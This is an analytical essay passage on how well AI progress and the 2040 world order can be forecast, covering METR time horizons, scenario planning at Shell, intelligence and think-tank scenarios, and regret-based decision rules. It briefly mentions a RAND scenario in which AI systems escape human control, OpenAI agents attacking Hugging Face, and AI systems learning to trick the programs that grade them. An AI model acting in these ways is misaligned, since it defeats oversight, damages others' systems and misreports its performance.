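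Forecasters have often changed their minds in response to such surprises. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, was predicting when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. He was right to change his forecast if the evidence had changed, but if three months of news can move the expected date by more than a year, precise dates for AI's effects on world politics are unreliable.

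### Longer tasks and real work

The measure AI forecasters use most is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR tests mostly software tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

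Even specialists have found this horizon hard to predict a year ahead. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to the January forecast, but it comes from a new set of harder tasks, so it cannot show which forecast was better.

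A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do equally long tasks at work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI, the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

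In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compares such measurements with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. He estimates that, on the usual trend, the best model on 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. He also finds that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast, implied task lengths more than 100 times those at either company.

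Naam's comparison is rough. He derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while some in 2025 seem to have overestimated how well it would do at work. How fast offices, factories and armies adopt AI matters more to the world order than test scores do, but forecasters have a shorter record of adoption to work from.

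### Why the trend cannot reach 2040

Since simple trends have beaten experts, it is tempting to extend METR's trend to 2040. From late November 2026 to January 2040 is a little over 157 months, which at 3.6 months each makes about 44 doublings. The result is

27 hours × 2⁴⁴ ≈ 475 trillion hours

That is some 50 billion years. Nobody could do such a task, so nobody could measure how long a person would take. The trend reaches a year of full-time work in the autumn of 2028 and a forty-year career in the spring of 2030, so the measure must lose its meaning long before 2040, even if AI keeps improving just as fast.

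It may do so even sooner. METR counts something as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months or years do break into smaller pieces. If AI could reliably do every 80-hour task, one system might divide up a project of any size and hand the pieces to others. She doubts that this would work completely, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole. But if it worked even fairly well, the longest single task AI could complete would no longer indicate how much it could do.

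Small errors in the growth rate also produce enormous errors in a forecast over thirteen years. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Compared with the slower rate, the faster one gives a horizon about 1.7 times as long after one year and more than 900 times as long by January 2040.

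Errors in the starting point matter much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, mainly because people differ in how long they take to complete tasks. At the current rate of growth, an error that large would make a forecast about four months early or late.

The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

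A trend that predicts next year well can be useless for predicting 2040, just as a child's growth between the ages of five and six predicts their height at seven but not at forty. Henry Adams extrapolated too far when he expected the rate of technological progress to head towards infinity by 2025. The limits of extrapolation are not a reason to expect slow progress, however.

### What people can know about 2040

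Some features of 2040 are fairly predictable because they already exist. Everyone who will be 14 or older at the end of that year had been born by the end of 2026. China had about 18 million births in 2016 and fewer than 10 million in 2022, so it will have little more than half as many 18-year-olds in 2040 as in 2034. Only a huge disaster or huge migration could change that proportion substantially.

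Population forecasts have a good record for this reason. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual number was about 3 per cent lower. Forecasts of the number of young children in 2040 are less reliable, because that number depends on people's decisions in the 2030s.

Geography will hardly change either. Taiwan will still be about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point, and an invading army would still have to cross the water. The American government will still owe money on 30-year bonds it sold in 2026, though inflation could make the debt much smaller in real terms. Many treaties will probably survive too. The UN Charter has no expiry date, and in 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. But a country can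 leave that treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Population in 2040 can be forecast reliably, but AI could make that forecast much less useful for predicting how powerful countries will be. A shortage of 18-year-olds would normally make it harder for China to find enough factory workers and soldiers, but the shortage may hardly matter if machines can do most of that work by 2040.

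Nobody can reliably forecast who will govern the United States or China in 2040, which companies or states will have the best AI, or whether the great powers will have fought a war. Tetlock and colleagues think it far-fetched that anyone could name an American president 25 years in advance. A change of president can alter alliances and trade rules that had looked stable for decades.

Even if each part of the world order is likely to stay the same, it can be unlikely that they all will. Suppose that five upheavals, such as a war over Taiwan or the end of NATO, each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, independently of one another. Each then has about a 25 per cent chance of happening within fourteen years (1 − 0.98¹⁴), but the chance that at least one of the five will happen is about 76 per cent (1 − 0.98⁷⁰).

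### Accurate forecasts and open choices

The poor record of AI forecasts does not show that people can choose what happens. Superforecasters were badly wrong about how AI would perform at the Mathematical Olympiad, but AI might have reached gold-medal level at about the same time whatever any one government or company had done.

A forecast can be accurate even when people could have chosen differently. One participant in Tetlock's 1997 study worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea, and put North Korea "5 to 10 years away" from the bomb. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The same person thought Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria had the means to build a bomb, but expected Israel and the United States to make it difficult. This was a forecast of what governments would choose to do. It was accurate partly because Israel and the United States kept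 making it difficult, and it might have failed if they had stopped.

Forecasters can also agree on a probability while disagreeing about what a government should do. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each gave North Korea an 18 per cent chance of getting a nuclear bomb within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other reversed the two numbers. Foreign aid that guaranteed the regime's survival would have raised the chance of a North Korean bomb to 90 per cent if the first person was right, but only to 20 per cent if the second was.

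To estimate its leverage, a government would need two forecasts, such as the chance of a war over Taiwan by 2040 with an AI treaty and the chance without one. Only one of them can ever be scored, because the government will either sign the treaty or not.

Even that score would not show how likely the war had been. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent or a billion times smaller. At 5 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 28 per cent chance of avoiding one for all 25 years.

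## What scenarios and strategic foresight can contribute

A government that can't forecast who will lead in AI in 2040 still has to decide before then what to build, what to buy and which agreements to sign. Scenarios can help it make those decisions. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. Planners use it to see how a plan would fare in that future. Strategic foresight is the organised study of several such futures to make better decisions now.

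### How a scenario exercise works

Suppose that in 2027 a European government has to choose between building its own AI data centres and renting AI from American companies. Its planners could go through six steps:

1. *Choose the decision and the period.* "What will the world be like?" is too broad. The planners want to know which plan would serve the country better until 2040.
2. *List the driving forces.* These might include the size of the workforce, the price of electricity, American export policy and the speed of AI progress.
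3. *Separate the near-certain from the uncertain.* The planners know roughly how many 30-year-olds the country will have in 2040, but not whether Washington will still let it use the best American models.
4. *Build contrasting futures.* A common technique is to take the two most important uncertainties and combine them. Fast or slow AI progress, with open or restricted access to foreign models, gives four futures.
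5. *Test the plans in each future.* Renting is cheap while access stays open but fails badly if Washington cuts it off. A third plan might do tolerably well in all four, for example owning enough computers for hospitals and the army and renting the rest.
6. *Set warning signs.* If Washington began to require licences for foreign customers, the government would start building more.

Pierre Wack directed scenario work at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios* (1985), he calls an event "predetermined" if it has already happened, or almost certainly will, but its consequences have not yet appeared. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people know that the flood will reach Benares about a week later.

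Wack also warned about the fourth step. At Shell's French company, his team had combined large or small supplies of natural gas with a strict or liberal oil policy. The four resulting scenarios were reasonable, but they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. To do better, the planners had to work out what the people in each scenario would want.

### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

In the 1960s Shell planned six years ahead and assumed that demand for oil would keep growing steadily. Then several long-range studies suggested that oil would soon become scarce enough for the sellers to set the terms. Wack's team examined each producing country. If Saudi Arabia pumped the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies expected of it by 1985, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had a good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, which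 gave it a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher production.

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, supply was disrupted in 1975, when an agreement between the companies and the producing countries was due for renegotiation. The other described what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. A "three-miracles" scenario, for example, required companies to find vast new reserves in every region at once, producers to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Managers who expected steady growth could see how much they were assuming.

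The shock came in the autumn of 1973, well before the date in the scenarios, when many parts of the company had still done little. Wack found that in the months after the presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had learned.

E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* describes Shell as better prepared than its rivals in 1973. But much of that story comes from Wack, who was assessing his own work. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, finds considerable "hyperbole" in management writers' accounts. BP had also foreseen, in a study of its own, that producers would limit supply. Shell used scenarios to persuade as well as to plan, and showed early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the producers' organisation.

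Nobody can know how Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios. Its managers were not always convinced of their value. The company nearly ended the practice at least three times, according to Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers in the Harvard Business Review (2013).

Scenarios can also help managers respond to events that the scenarios did not include. Vecchiato's study of Shell's business in Russia found that the company's scenarios missed important changes there. But they had drawn managers' attention to gas, pipelines and an increasingly interventionist government, so the managers noticed the changes and responded well. For almost a decade Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia, but it pulled out after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

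For thinking about 2040, the most useful part of Shell's method is probably its study of the producers' interests. Planners could ask what China, India or a large AI company would gain from a treaty, and what each would do if it fell behind.

### Five futures from American intelligence

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is the best-known official attempt to describe the world order of that year. The council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, set out five scenarios:

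- *Renaissance of Democracies.* The United States and its allies prosper through rapid technical progress, while China and Russia stagnate.
- *A World Adrift.* The major powers largely ignore international rules, and nobody leads.
- *Competitive Coexistence.* The United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology.
- *Separate Silos.* The world splits into blocs that try to be self-sufficient.
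- *Tragedy and Mobilization.* After a global food crisis, the European Union and China lead a coalition to reform the international system.

The National Intelligence Council's analysts began with four structural forces (population, the environment, economics and technology) and then considered how people might respond. *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* calls these forces "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". That is reasonable for population but much less so for technology. ChatGPT, for example, appeared only twenty months after the report.

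The scenarios themselves have held up better, because they differ mainly in what governments and societies choose to do. American chip controls and China's efforts to make its own chips resemble Separate Silos. The trade truce and AI talks between Washington and Beijing look more like Competitive Coexistence. Parts of several scenarios can occur in the same year, so planners should be slow to announce that one has come true.

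### Eight futures for AGI and five for AI

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews. The eight scenarios differ in whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and in who gains power from it.

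| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | "The New '90s": America dominates |
| Its adversaries gain | "Cold War 2": China draws level | "Authoritarian Advantage": China dominates |
| Both lose power | "The Wild Frontier": even small groups can use AGI | "The AGI Coup": AI systems escape human control |
| Development is halted or slowed | "The Corked Bottle": a treaty follows an accident | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": China risks war to avoid falling behind |

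The arrival of AGI is fixed in six of the eight futures, but governments can influence who has it. Export controls on chips, for example, could limit development to a few developers, while cheaper training methods would spread it. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for their impact, not their likelihood. They acknowledge that their interviewees were mostly AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to the technology. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China without judging whether or when it will arrive.

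Events have made some of the RAND futures look less likely. In The New '90s, other countries are more than a year behind American AGI, but by December 2026 China's best models were only months behind the best public American ones. In The Corked Bottle, an AI disaster leads to a treaty with international monitoring. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 but did much less damage than the disaster in that scenario, and the United States and China agreed only on a channel for handling incidents.

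The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also uses centralisation as one of its two main variables. The other is whether AI research done by AI brings rapid progress or progress levels off. The centre's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. It treats some disruption as certain, because even today's AI would change work and culture if widely adopted. The endings depend partly on choices, such as whether a company publishes a powerful model that criminals can modify.

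In the scenario "Plateau", a shortage of data and money has slowed AI progress by late 2026, and talk of an arms race has largely faded. In reality, AI was still improving quickly at that point, and the United States and China were still competing over it. But the scenario was right that coding agents would become routine and that AI systems would learn to trick the programs that grade them. Progress could still stall in 2028, but at a much higher level than in the scenario.

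### Choosing without knowing the odds

Scenarios show how each policy might fare, but a government still has to choose a policy. It can do this without estimating how likely each future is, by comparing *regrets*. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the result of the best policy for that future.

The table shows invented payoffs for three policies, with regrets in brackets. "Hedge" means continuing to develop AI while paying for safety research, protecting important computer systems and negotiating with the rival.

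| Policy | The rival races, and AI stays safe | Racing makes AI dangerous | The rival would match restraint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 (0) | 0 (6) | 2 (6) | 6 |
| Restrain | 3 (7) | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 |
| Hedge | 7 (3) | 5 (1) | 6 (2) | 3 |

Hedging is not the best policy in any future, but it never falls more than 3 short of the best. A government that wants to avoid a serious mistake would therefore hedge.

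Even a rough probability can improve on this rule. Suppose the government gives the first future probability *p* and divides the rest equally between the other two. The expected values are then 1 + 9*p* for racing, 7 − 4*p* for restraint and 5.5 + 1.5*p* for hedging. Hedging is best if *p* is between about 27 and 60 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent sure of the first future should race, and one that gives it 10 per cent should choose restraint. The government can therefore choose well without a precise forecast, but hedging is a poor choice if it has strong evidence about which future is coming.

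The rule is also logically flawed, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. For example, a fourth policy might be worth 13 if racing makes AI dangerous and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret would be 10, so the government would reject it. But adding it would raise the largest regret of hedging to 8 while leaving that of restraint at 7, so the rule would now favour restraint.

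The most disputable number in the table is the 7 for hedging when the rival races. It implies that a country can take precautions and still keep most of what it would have won. People who think rivalry leaves states little choice would say the hedger loses. If the 7 became a 3, the largest regret from hedging would be 7, and racing, whose largest regret is 6, would be the safest choice.

In 1973, Shell's planners made a similar calculation by adding two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late. They did not believe in either, but used them to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive.

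Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and other researchers developed at RAND, extends this idea to far more futures than people could write stories about. Ten uncertainties with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan in thousands of combinations and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across most futures, even if people still disagree about which ones are likely.

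RAND has used the method to study the water supply of the Colorado River, where a model can calculate how full the reservoirs would be in a drought. Nobody has an equally good model of how the Chinese government would respond to an American lead in AI. For world politics, the method may therefore be more useful for finding the assumptions that make a plan fail than for choosing the best plan.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy along these lines in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy's name recalls Cold War planning, in which a country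 whose missiles could survive an attack had less reason to fire first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience and risk management to be central to national AI strategy.

Resilience can encourage racing by making a disaster less damaging. In the two-state race, restraint was the best reply to restraint when the risk of disaster was at least (*V* − *R*) ÷ *D*, or 20 per cent. If better defences halved the damage *D* from 30 to 15, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. But good defences also make it harder for a winner to dominate the loser. If they reduced the prize *V* from 10 to 7 as well, the threshold would return to 20 per cent. A government that wants resilience to discourage racing therefore has to protect itself against domination as well as accidents.

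### Whether foresight improves decisions

Many organisations use scenarios, but that is weak evidence that scenarios work. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using them by 1981. When they reviewed the research, they found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, and the participants in all three were students.

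In one of those experiments, business students who worked with scenarios became less confident in their forecasts, while in another, psychology students became more confident. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to the wording of a problem. Another study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more money to spend on planning.

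Phadnis and colleagues tested the method on people with real decisions to make. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies, where experts considered which roads, railways and ports the region would need over the next 30 years. Each expert studied one scenario in a group and divided 100 points among the proposed investments. They could also veto any that would be wasteful in that scenario. The groups then compared results to find investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

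The workshops changed 55 per cent of the experts' judgements at one agency and 69 per cent at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. Experts came to favour an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had studied and to oppose it if it was not. After seeing all the scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing.

That preference could be valuable for 2040, since a flexible plan is easier to change when a surprise comes. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The results also don't show that the new judgements were better. Researchers would have to wait decades to see which roads the region needed, and even then luck would make it hard to tell whether the judgements had been good.

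The evidence on AI exercises is no stronger. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which policymakers and others respond to an imagined AI crisis. Officials may well learn from these, as pilots do from flight simulators, but engineers already understand how the simulated aircraft behaves, and nobody understands AI crises that well.

### How scenarios can mislead

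People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though its story was only one of the ways relations could end.

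*Three worlds in 2035*, by Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, includes a story of this kind. A doomsday cult uses AI to make a deadlier smallpox, intelligence services stop it at the last minute, the great powers decide to cooperate, and they found an agency to oversee AI and biology. Even if each of these four events had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a probability of about 6 per cent. Engelke and colleagues state plainly that their worlds are not forecasts, but readers may remember the story better than that warning.

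Studying several futures can lead people to overestimate how likely they are. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* describes exercises in which experts who worked through many scenarios for Canada or Japan raised their probabilities for so many of them that the totals came to well over 100 per cent. The best remedy is to use scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan and to get any probabilities separately, from forecasters who have to make them add up to 100 per cent.

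Sponsors can also steer scenarios away from futures they don't want to discuss. Shell's planners questioned their managers' assumptions about oil supply but left out climate change, the greatest long-term threat to the oil business. Andersson found almost nothing in Shell's archives about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the company did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s.

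Governments face the same temptation. American intelligence agencies may not recommend policies, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040*, and this rule gives their analysts some distance from politics. But in August 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that it was closing the group behind *Global Trends*, and said that the draft of the next edition had promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Independent organisations can fill part of the gap. For instance, Engelke and colleagues describe a 2035 in which China has become the most influential power and Taiwan has accepted a settlement on Beijing's terms without a war.

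Many AI scenarios also leave out political opposition. In the eight RAND futures, a treaty after an accident or a crisis between the great powers can halt AGI, but voters, unions and courts never do. In one ending of CFG's Plateau, crowds protest in major capitals, but only after a dangerous model has spread too widely for anyone to recall it, though CFG warns that many people underestimate social resistance. Planners who use only futures in which the public reacts have already assumed part of the answer to whether people can choose the order of 2040. They could fairly easily add a future in which, for example, local campaigns block most new data centres in the United States but not in China.

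Finally, publishing a scenario may help to bring it about. A Chinese official who reads an American study in which China risks war over AI might conclude that Washington is preparing for war. Shell used its scenarios to promote a future in which large oil companies still had an important role, though Andersson's evidence shows Shell's intent more clearly than how many people it persuaded.

A frightening story can also help prevent what it describes. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most one of many influences on that decision. But people who publish scenarios about an AI race could reduce the danger by including futures in which both sides hold back and explaining what each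 would have to do to get there.

### What foresight can and cannot do for 2040

Foresight can help governments to:

- find policies that would be useful in most futures, such as a well-rehearsed channel for AI incidents;
- discover what a plan depends on, for instance whether chip controls would still work if China made its own advanced chips by 2032;
- tell decisions they can reverse, such as granting an export licence, from those they cannot, such as allowing a company to publish a dangerous model;
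- agree in advance on what would make them change course, before anyone has a political reason to ignore it.

Foresight cannot:

- tell them how likely any of the futures is;
- prepare them equally for everything, even though *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop, urges governments to plan for a full range of futures that includes superintelligence within five years;
- decide whose interests count, since officials in Beijing, Washington and Nairobi would put different numbers in the regret table;
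- give a small country influence over the great powers, although it may help that country to cope with what they do;
- make officials act on what they have learned.
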